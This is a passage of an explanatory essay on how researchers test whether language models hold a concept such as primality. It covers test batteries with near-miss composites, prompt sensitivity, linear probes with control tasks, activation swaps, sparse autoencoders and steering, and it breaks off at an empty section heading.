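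However, the step came with longer training, and the network's size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. The training examples mattered more. When Charton included many more small numbers, the best base-10 network gave 48 of the 100 answers correctly instead of 13.

A tester can apply Charton's method to primes by grouping composite numbers according to their smallest prime factor. A model that divides only by 2, 3 and 5 will correctly classify all composites divisible by any of those numbers and misclassify the rest. A model that has the general concept but makes random division errors should lose accuracy more gradually as the smallest prime factor grows.

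### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Asking for a definition seems a more direct test of a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* with seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models had to define each concept, judge whether examples fitted it, produce their own example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

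The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with half for guessing. The paper reports this error rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. After a correct definition, they also failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

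Mancoridis and colleagues explain why definitions work better as a test for people. They treat a person's understanding of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct function *f*\*. People misunderstand a concept in relatively few ways, so a small set of questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings, and a person who answers them all correctly must have *f*\*. This inference fails for models if they misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, because the questions were chosen to catch human mistakes. For example, few people who can define a prime would use a rule that stops at 5, so teachers rarely test for it.

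The researchers also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge its own output in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means a model was always consistent and 1 means it was no more consistent than chance, scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A high score is evidence of confusion, but a model that repeats the same error can still score low. For example, a model that tests for primes by dividing only by 2, 3 and 5 might offer 77 as a prime and later confirm that it is one.

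These experiments don't fully separate understanding a concept from the other skills needed to use it. Writing a Shakespearean sonnet takes rhyme and metre as well as knowledge of the form, and judging whether internet forum posts showed a psychological bias required experts. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people fail the same tasks, so it is unclear how often people can define a concept but not use it. Models fail to use concepts they can define often enough that a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding.

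When the researchers also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with a concept, the models they credited did only modestly better on ten further examples. Asking different kinds of question should therefore help more than adding questions of the same kind.

### A battery for primality

A test of primality along these lines might combine the following parts. The examples are invented.

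| Part of the test | Example | Other explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of primes and composites | 200 of each, with separate scores | The model always gives the same answer |
| Near-misses | 8,633, which is 89 × 97 | It checks only small divisors |
| Larger numbers | Four or five digits instead of two | It has memorised a list |
| Unfamiliar wording | Can 8,633 chairs stand in equal rows, with at least two rows and two chairs in each? | It reacts to the word "prime" |
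| Giving and using the definition | Define a prime, then explain why 1 and 51 are not prime | It can only recite |
| Inference from "*n* is prime" | If *n* is prime, how many divisors does *n*² have? (Three) | It has the concept but divides badly |
| Use inside another task | Add up the primes in 51, 53, 54, 77 | It applies the concept only when asked directly |

In the last example, the wrong answers can also show how a model chose which numbers to add. The correct sum is 53. A model that adds every number gets 235, one that checks only the last digit gets 181, and one that rejects multiples of 2, 3 and 5 gets 130. Tests usually record all three as the same mistake.

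Larger numbers matter because lists of small primes are common in training text, so a model may have memorised them. Memorisation can also affect other tests. In a talk on evaluating language models, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed to a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 solved every problem published before 5 September 2021 and none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers.

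Unfamiliar wording matters because particular numbers and words can trigger a stock reply. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes open models that called the prime 10,463 composite and factorised it as 103 × 101, which is actually 10,403. They gave the same false factors in response to a nonsense sentence about a "magnificent 10463 prime number". The models evidently associated the factors with the digits and the word "prime", so a model that correctly answers "not prime" should still earn little credit if its factors are wrong.

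A tester can also replace the word with an invented one and define it in the prompt. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) reports a related experiment with fictional languages. Models received only a description of each language's rules, with no sample sentences, and the rules went against common patterns in ordinary text. Performance varied between models, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. So a model can apply some rules it has only seen described. Similarly, a model that sorts numbers correctly after reading the definition of an invented word may have taken the concept from the prompt.

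Graders also need to decide what counts as explaining a concept. *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, rejects a proposed key idea if it names a theorem without stating the property of the problem that makes the theorem apply. For primality, "51 is composite by the definition of a prime" would fail that standard, and "51 is 3 × 17" would pass.

The last part of the battery can show that a model has information it doesn't use. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, an informal experiment, models chose between betting that a 1,024-sided die would land on a prime and betting that it would not. There are 172 primes in this range, so the chance of a prime is about 17%. If the first bet pays 50, a rational player should switch to the second once it pays more than about 10.1. When asked directly for the probability, without being allowed to reason, the models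 all gave close estimates, but their bets did not reflect them. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never switched, while GPT-4.1 behaved as if primes were more common than they are.

Testers who infer that a model has a concept from its success at another task also need to check its method, though what counts as a shortcut depends on the ability they are testing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a problem that required finding six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. The paper treats this as a failure to use the intended number theory. But it is good evidence that the model has the concept of a prime, since the model tested for primality without being told to.

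### The concept and the calculation

A model can understand primality and still misjudge whether a large number is prime. To show by division that a number just under 10,000 is prime, it has to try all 25 primes up to 97. If it makes a mistake in 1% of divisions, it will get all 25 right only 78% of the time. For a 20-digit number, there can be more than 450 million primes to try. Faster methods exist, but they also require long calculations, so a wrong answer at that size is almost no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

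Language models become unreliable even at addition when the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of two numbers, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually calculated the sum with a short program. The other models' errors are weak evidence that they lacked the concept of addition.

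A model's answers also depend heavily on whether it can write out its steps. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* argues from widely held conjectures about computation that this is too little to decide in a single step whether a large number is prime. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models performed very poorly on multiplication and division unless they could reason at length first, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

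A tester can remove most of the calculation from the question. One way is to tell the model that 8,633 = 89 × 97 and ask whether 8,633 is prime. A model that still answers "yes" has a problem with the concept or with the question, since it had no division to do. Another way is to give the model a calculator that only divides, and record which divisions it requests. If it tries the primes in order, stops when one divides exactly, and otherwise continues to the square root, it knows the procedure. If it always stops after 5, it is using the shortcut. A third way is to ask the question about the divisors of *n*², which requires no division.

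These tests can distinguish two models that score the same on ordinary questions. One might get half the near-misses wrong but answer correctly whenever it is given the factors, and draw the right inferences from "*n* is prime", in which case it needs better arithmetic. The other might do well on two-digit numbers but ignore the factors it is given and get the inferences wrong, which would be much better evidence of a missing concept.

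### How newer models do

The 2023 results are now useful mainly as lessons in designing tests. The most recent study with a dedicated set of primality questions seems to be *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025), which tested five models around the start of 2025 on 25 numbers of up to 54 digits. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, did best. The most common mistakes were on large primes.

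The models also often mistook composites of the form 2^*p* − 1 for primes, though they recognised actual primes of that form, such as 2³¹ − 1, whatever their size. They accepted 2²⁷ − 1, for example, which is easy to rule out: 27 is a multiple of 3, so the number is divisible by 2³ − 1 = 7. One would expect this pattern if the models had remembered well-known primes or reacted to the form of the expression. The instructions for this part did not forbid running code, so the scores don't measure unaided ability either.

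Later evidence is less direct but points to much better performance. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on 100 short mathematical questions, some about primality, while the small and older Gemma 2 2B scored 22%. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including a multiplication of two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025. Such models should find it easy to divide a four-digit number by 25 small primes if they can write down their work.

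A model that identifies primes flawlessly when it can reason in writing may still rely on a shortcut when it must answer immediately in one word. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A comparison of a small and a large model should therefore let both reason to the same extent. Otherwise, a jump in the score may come from the format of the test.

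### When a prompt fails

The GPT-4 study also measured how much the wording of a question can matter. Chen and colleagues gave each model the same 1,000 numbers twice, once asking only for "Yes" or "No" and once also asking it to think step by step:

| Model version | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
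| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the March GPT-4 did little better than guessing. The second prompt failed for different reasons in different versions. The June GPT-4 gave no steps when asked for them, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters. The March GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and its reasoning afterwards. In one case the reasoning correctly concluded that 17,077 is prime, but the test scored the initial "No" and marked the answer wrong.

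Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in the first and most expensive stage of training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, so failure under one prompt shows only that this prompt did not bring the ability out. This problem may be worse for small models, since Hu and Frank found that demanding test formats generally lower their performance more than that of large models.

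No number of failed prompts can prove that a model lacks a concept, but a control strengthens the case. Suppose a small model correctly answers "Is 8,631 a multiple of 9?" and similar questions in a given format, so it can evidently handle the format and do some arithmetic. If it then answers in the same format that 8,633 (89 × 97) is prime, and neither rewording the question nor adding reasoning improves its answers on composite numbers that look prime, fewer explanations remain. One is that the model represents primality but never uses it, which only tests inside the network can detect.

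What a model's success after worked examples shows depends on what the examples contain. Ten numbers labeled "prime" or "not prime" carry at most ten bits of information in their labels. That is enough to pick one of 1,024 rules the model already has, but hardly enough to teach it a general rule that it lacks. If the model sorts near-misses correctly after seeing only ten labels, it probably had the concept before. Ten complete solutions, however, spell out the procedure. A model that succeeds after reading them has shown that it can divide and follow a method, but it may have learned the method from the prompt. If the examples contain only easy numbers, the model may infer the rule about 2, 3 and 5 from them.

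The same question applies to fine-tuning, which researchers also use to forecast sudden gains. A few hundred labelled numbers might bring out a concept that the model had already formed, but several million could teach it one from scratch, as Charton's networks learned divisibility from answers alone. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could fine-tune a randomly initialised copy of the network on the same examples. If the copy does as well as the original on new near-misses, the examples taught the skill. If only the original succeeds, it learned something useful in its earlier training. That could be primality itself or just a component such as division, so the researcher would also need to fine-tune a model that can divide but is known not to have been trained on primes.

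## Testing for a concept inside the network

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for primality directly, even if no prompt brings it out.

### Training a probe for primes

To train a probe, the researcher gives the model one number at a time and records the activations at one layer, at the number's last token. These form a list **h** of perhaps a few thousand values. A linear probe converts the list into a probability:

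P(prime) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · (**h** − **h̄**) + *b*)))

Here **h̄** is the average of **h** over the training numbers, **w** contains one weight per activation, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b*, but not the model, so that primes get a high probability and other numbers a low one. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each number's activations lie.

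If there are more activations than training numbers, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so the researcher has to test it on new numbers. For example, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

Testing on new numbers can reveal memorisation but not shortcuts. That study found that models encode a number's decimal digits, and *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found that they encode its size. Both digits and size are related to primality. A probe that reads only the last digit would score 84% on a balanced test of four-digit primes and random composites. The same rule would also score 84% on the questions Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.

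A better test again uses near-misses. There are 1,061 four-digit primes and 996 four-digit composites with no prime factor below 10, so a researcher can match most primes with a composite of similar size and the same last digit, such as the prime 8,623 with the composite 8,633 (89 × 97). Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 or 7 then can't distinguish the primes from the composites. A probe that detects only divisibility by 11 would still get 61% on the full set, compared with 52% for always answering "prime", so it is worth reporting the results separately for each smallest prime factor of the composites.

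### What the probe itself may have learned

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure called selectivity to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

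| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the largest could memorise random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% part-of-speech accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

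*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels at ELMo's first layer but only about 65% at the second, which suggests that the activations matter too. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify individual words from the activations.

Random labels are a useful control for primes only if the same numbers appear in training and testing, because no probe can predict random labels for new numbers better than chance. Hewitt and Liang make the same point about new words. A more useful control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning, to check that its probes did not rely only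 on position. With primes, a researcher could shuffle the labels among numbers that share a last digit. A probe that relies only on the last digit would score about 84% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

A probe may also combine facts that the model keeps separate. If the activations mark multiples of 2, 3 and 5 along three different directions, a linear probe can add up the three signals and classify all remaining numbers as prime, even if the model never does so. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a transformer, designed by hand to find smallest prime factors, in which it is hard to tell whether the probe or the model combines the facts. It has 65 neurons, one for each prime up to 316, and each is active only if its prime divides the input. A number between 317 and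 99,999 is prime if none of them is active. No neuron stands for "prime", but a linear probe could read primality from the 65 neurons, and the network's own output depends on whether they are all inactive.

### When a probe finds nothing

A model may represent a concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose it places the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle. The angle identifies each digit exactly, but odd and even digits alternate, so a straight line across the circle can put at most six of the ten on the correct side. A linear probe limited to that plane would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't distinguish odd from even. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found something similar in real models doing three-digit arithmetic. Linear probes did poorly at reading a model's answer from its activations, while other probes, including one that reads an angle,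 did well in the deeper layers.

The researcher may also have looked at the wrong layer or token, or trained the probe on too few numbers. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a concept but more likely to learn the task itself.

A probe's failure to find a concept in one model is more informative if the same probe finds it in another. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a linear probe read the last digits of two numbers from a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, with accuracies of 87% and 98%. For the last digit of their sum, it reached only 13%, where guessing gives 10%. In a version of the model trained differently, the probe for the sum reached 85%. The first version apparently had the last digits of both numbers at the probed point in the network but had not combined them, at least not in a linear form.

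### Erasing a concept or swapping it

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe how Elazar and colleagues did this by erasing the direction a probe had found and measuring how much worse the model then did. If **u** is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the new activations are

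**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · (**h** − **h̄**)) **u**.

After **u** is erased, the probe gives every number the same score for primality, while everything at right angles to **u** is unchanged. If the model relies on this direction, it should fail at sums of primes but still do ordinary sums. Erasing a random direction should have little effect on either. As with removing attention heads, a lack of effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. An effect can also mislead, because the direction may carry information about a number's size or last digit as well.

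Swapping activations between inputs tests a more specific prediction. In an approach called causal abstraction, the researcher writes a simple procedure that the network might be following. For sums of primes, the procedure could set a variable *P* to 1 for each prime and 0 for every other number, then add up the numbers with *P* = 1. The hypothesis is that some part of the network's activations plays the role of *P*. If it does, copying that part from one input to another should change the network's answer exactly as the corresponding change to *P* changes the procedure's result.

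For example, a model that adds up primes should answer 5 for the list 91, 5 and 76 for the list 71, 5. The researcher patches the activations at 91 with those at 71, but only along the direction **u**:

**h**′(91) = **h**(91) + (**u** · (**h**(71) − **h**(91))) **u**

If **u** carries primality, the model should now treat 91 as a prime and answer 96, which is not the correct answer to either list. An answer of 76 would again mean that the patch had carried over the number itself, and an answer of 5 that the model ignored the change. The same swap should also affect other questions about 91:

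| Question | Before the swap | If **u** carries primality | If **u** only favours the word "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the primes in 91, 5 | 5 | 96 | 5 |
| Is 91 prime? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How many divisors does 91 have? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| What is 91 + 5? | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The divisor question gives weaker evidence than the sum, because a model could answer it from the factors 7 and 13 without using *P*. The researcher should repeat the swap with many pairs and report how often the answer matches the prediction.

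The direction that works best for detecting a concept with a probe may not be the one the model uses. Distributed Alignment Search therefore trains a direction so that swapping values along it between inputs produces the predicted answers. According to Wang and colleagues, Arora and colleagues used this method to follow the development of grammatical mechanisms during training. The search may find a direction that can control the answer but that the model doesn't normally use to produce it, so the researcher should test the direction on numbers and questions left out of the search.

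### Divisibility in real models

No published study seems to have tested directly whether a language model represents primality. The closest is a study of remainders. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained linear probes to read the remainder after division by numbers from 2 to 10. They used token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, for whole numbers below 1,000. These are some of their scores, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

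| Model | Parameters | Division by 2 | By 3 | By 5 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99 | −4 | 99 | −9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 100 | −10 | 98 | −13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100 | 34 | 100 | −7 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 100 | 99 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 100 | 74 | 100 | −10 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 100 | 49 | 100 | −8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
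| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100 | 99 | 100 | 84 |

Division by 3 looks like a concept that small models lack and larger ones have. But size is not the only influence, because Mamba does better than a model more than twice its size. Across the three Llama models, the score rises in two steps, of 40 and 26 points. A model may also work out a remainder in later layers without storing it in the embedding. When Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of the seven smaller models on longer numbers, the probes still predicted remainders after division by 7 no better than chance.

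The number base partly explains which divisors models learn easily, as in Charton's experiments. When Fu and colleagues trained models to add in base 15, a different set of remainders became readable: those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

These differences could easily mislead a study of primality. Each extra divisor a model checks for raises its score on a test of primes, so a probe's accuracy could rise with model size just because larger models had learned to check for more divisors, and researchers could mistake this for a growing concept of primality.

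There is also some causal evidence that models use number features of this kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of a result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier work showed that switching off a model's arithmetic neurons severely damages its arithmetic but has comparatively little effect on many other abilities. These neurons include several types, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the ones that respond to remainders.

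### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only the concept the researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features and is trained to reconstruct each activation vector accurately as a sum of only a few of them. A researcher then has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

The website Neuronpedia catalogues such features, and some have labels that mention primes. A language model labelled one feature in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 "prime numbers greater than 1". This feature makes the words "prime", "composite" and "itself" more likely, which would be useful in any text about primes, whether or not the model can recognise one. Even Pythia-70M, a tiny model, has a feature for the term "prime". A better test would be to give the model the prime 8,623 and the composite 8,633, without mentioning primes,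 and see whether the feature responds only to 8,623.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models or checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In their method, the activations **a**_θ(*x*) from every checkpoint θ at a token *x* determine a single set of feature strengths:

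**f**(*x*) = σ(Σ_θ *W*_enc,θ **a**_θ(*x*) + **b**_enc)

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each checkpoint then has its own matrix *W*_dec,θ for turning the shared strengths back into its activations:

**â**_θ(*x*) = *W*_dec,θ **f**(*x*) + **b**_dec,θ

Each column of *W*_dec,θ is one feature's direction at that checkpoint. If the model has not yet formed the feature, training pushes the column's length towards zero, so plotting the length over the checkpoints shows when the feature appeared.

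Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some gradually and some abruptly, and usually lasted once formed. More complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31 in a sample of 100 features whose complexity a language model rated. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits the evidence that an induction head depends on looking back one position.

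Ge and colleagues also tested whether the model used the features. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. The most important feature changed several times during training, so a model can keep an ability while replacing the features it depends on. The researchers caution that they studied only Pythia models and fairly simple tasks.

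*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features could change from responding to particular tokens to responding to whole grammatical groups, even after accuracy had stopped rising. A model might similarly replace a list of memorised primes with a general rule without improving on a test of small numbers. But a crosscoder gives a feature the same strength on a given text at every checkpoint. If a feature first responded to odd numbers and later only to primes, the crosscoder would probably show two features, one fading and one growing, or a blend of the two.

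A feature's absence from the dictionary is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, because dictionaries are incomplete. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used dictionaries to follow how Pythia and OLMo-2 models learn to turn activations into output tokens, and those dictionaries left 8% to 19% of the variance unexplained. A rare concept could easily be in that remainder.

Probes can also track a concept through training. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They also measured how much of the gradient of the training loss lay along each probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control probe. For 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model, and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model, this measure first peaked before the probe's selectivity rose fastest. Training may therefore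 already be shaping a concept before a probe can detect it well. The early measurements are less certain, though, because they rely on the directions of probes that do not yet work well.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that image models could use a concept well before they did so in response to ordinary prompts. They trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles. Each prompt was a short list of numbers that specified a colour and a size. The models trained on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine colour and size in a way that was not in its training images.

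The models learned a concept faster if it made more difference to the image, for example if the red and blue contrasted more strongly. When asked for a small blue circle, they first got only the more noticeable concept right and might draw a small red one. Later in training, their drawings turned abruptly towards the correct combination. To find out what had changed, Park and colleagues tested checkpoints from five runs in three ways:

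| Method | What the researchers did | When the model drew small blue circles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Asked for the usual blue | From about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated prompt | Asked for a stronger blue | From about 6,000 steps in all runs |
| Steering | Added a "blue" direction to the model's internal version of the prompt and subtracted a "large" one | From about 6,000 steps in all runs |

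In the successful runs, the ability was therefore present about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts revealed it. In the other runs, it was present but ordinary prompts never revealed it during training. The researchers tried several strengths of steering and took the best of five exaggerated colours, which favours these methods. But the same choices were available before 6,000 steps, when neither method worked. Since both began to work at about the same time, the model had probably changed.

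The researchers also replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes the prompt with the same part from the final checkpoint. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as steering. The rest of the network could evidently already draw small blue circles by then, and the connection from the prompt developed later.

The gap between steering and ordinary prompts was larger in a test with photographs of faces. Park and colleagues trained a model on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked for women with hats. Ordinary prompts still failed after two million training steps, while steering worked from about 500,000. Training on incomplete prompts could also hide an ability. In an experiment with coloured shapes, the researchers left the colour out of half the training prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue triangles.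 Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts were simple and most of their data artificial. Their experiments also compare stages of training, not model sizes, and use images instead of text. But they show that a model can already have an ability while failing an ordinary test of it in every run. A small language model that fails all the test questions about primes might similarly have the concept and lack only the connection between the prompt and the concept.

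Steering could help test whether a model already has the concept, provided the researcher doesn't supply it. Adding a "prime" direction only at the primes in a list would reveal which numbers to sum, as would copying a larger model's attention pattern. Adding the same vector at every number avoids this problem. If that were enough for the model to sum the primes in new lists, including lists with composites such as 8,633, it could already distinguish primes from composites.

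If steering also fails, the researcher should try the same methods on the larger model. If they fail there too, the methods may be too weak to find primality. If probes, swaps and steering all find it in the larger model and none finds it in the smaller one, the case for a missing concept is much stronger. The smaller model could still represent primality in a form that these methods don't detect.

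## Finding out whether a missing concept caused a particular jump

Suppose only the larger of two models can add up the primes in a list, and prompts, probes and swaps all suggest that only the larger one has the concept of primality. The missing concept may still not have caused the jump, because the models differ in many other ways. The main rival explanation is that the smaller model has every component of the task but can't combine them.

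### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models often answered each step correctly on its own but got the whole question wrong. A model's compositionality gap is the share of questions it gets wrong among those whose separate steps it can answer. The gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

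Khandelwal and Pavlick found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) that newer models still have the gap. Their four tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
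| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49% → 18% |

The gap was no smaller for the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. These figures are averages over four tasks, so they don't show whether the gap closed suddenly on any one of them.

A model can also get a single step right by luck. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted a fact as known only if the model answered several wordings of the question correctly. They then asked the models which of two events came first. Three models of similar size each knew 88% to 90% of the facts. On questions about facts they knew, Qwen3 got 0 of 17 wrong, Qwen2.5 got 3 of 25 wrong, and DeepHermes got 9 of 19 wrong. The samples are small, and the difference between the two Qwen models could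 be chance, but DeepHermes clearly had more trouble combining what it knew. Because the models were similar in size and knowledge, the cause is probably DeepHermes's training.

Putting the facts in the prompt does not remove the problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three sentences stating people's birth years and three more, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33% of the time. After a trillion tokens of training, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and all the smaller models stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing. Yet every model scored at least 99% when a similar prompt stated the year directly. That easier test checks whether a model can read a year from the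 prompt, but not whether it can follow a "same year as" sentence, so a weak component skill could still explain part of the failure.

### Why a model can't always use what it knows

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one reason a model may know two facts but fail to combine them. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts, presenting every fact singly but only some of them combined in two-step questions. The networks later answered new two-step questions if they had seen the second fact in combinations. Otherwise, they stayed near chance, however long they trained.

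By the fifth layer, the networks had identified the item that links the two facts, such as the author in a question about a book. The layers above it then had to look up the second fact. But for facts the networks had seen only on their own, the lower layers had learned to do the lookup, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an output. The upper layers therefore couldn't retrieve the second fact, even though the network had stored it.

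Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though the training included no two-step questions. The training also added no layers, so the original network already had enough layers to answer more of these questions.

Similarly, a model might compute whether 91 is prime only in its last few layers, in time to answer a direct question but too late for the layers that add to use the result. It would pass a test of primality but fail at sums of primes, and a larger model might succeed because it identifies primes in an earlier layer.

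Supplying more facts would not help such a model. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of single-step questions, such as who someone's closest friend is, but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when that friend was born. Two-step accuracy was equally low in models of 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. Adding two-step statements about some of the people taught the models to combine facts only about those people. Accuracy on new questions rose to as much as 76% for them but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

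Larger models show a milder version of this. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned during fine-tuning but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

A correct answer to a two-step question also doesn't prove that the model worked through both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because that name and hers often appear together. Khandelwal and Pavlick likewise found that Llama 3 could give the birth year of a film's director without any detectable trace of the director in its internal states. So a model's score on a composite task can rise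 because it has learned a direct association, without any change in how well it knows the components or combines them.

### Too few steps

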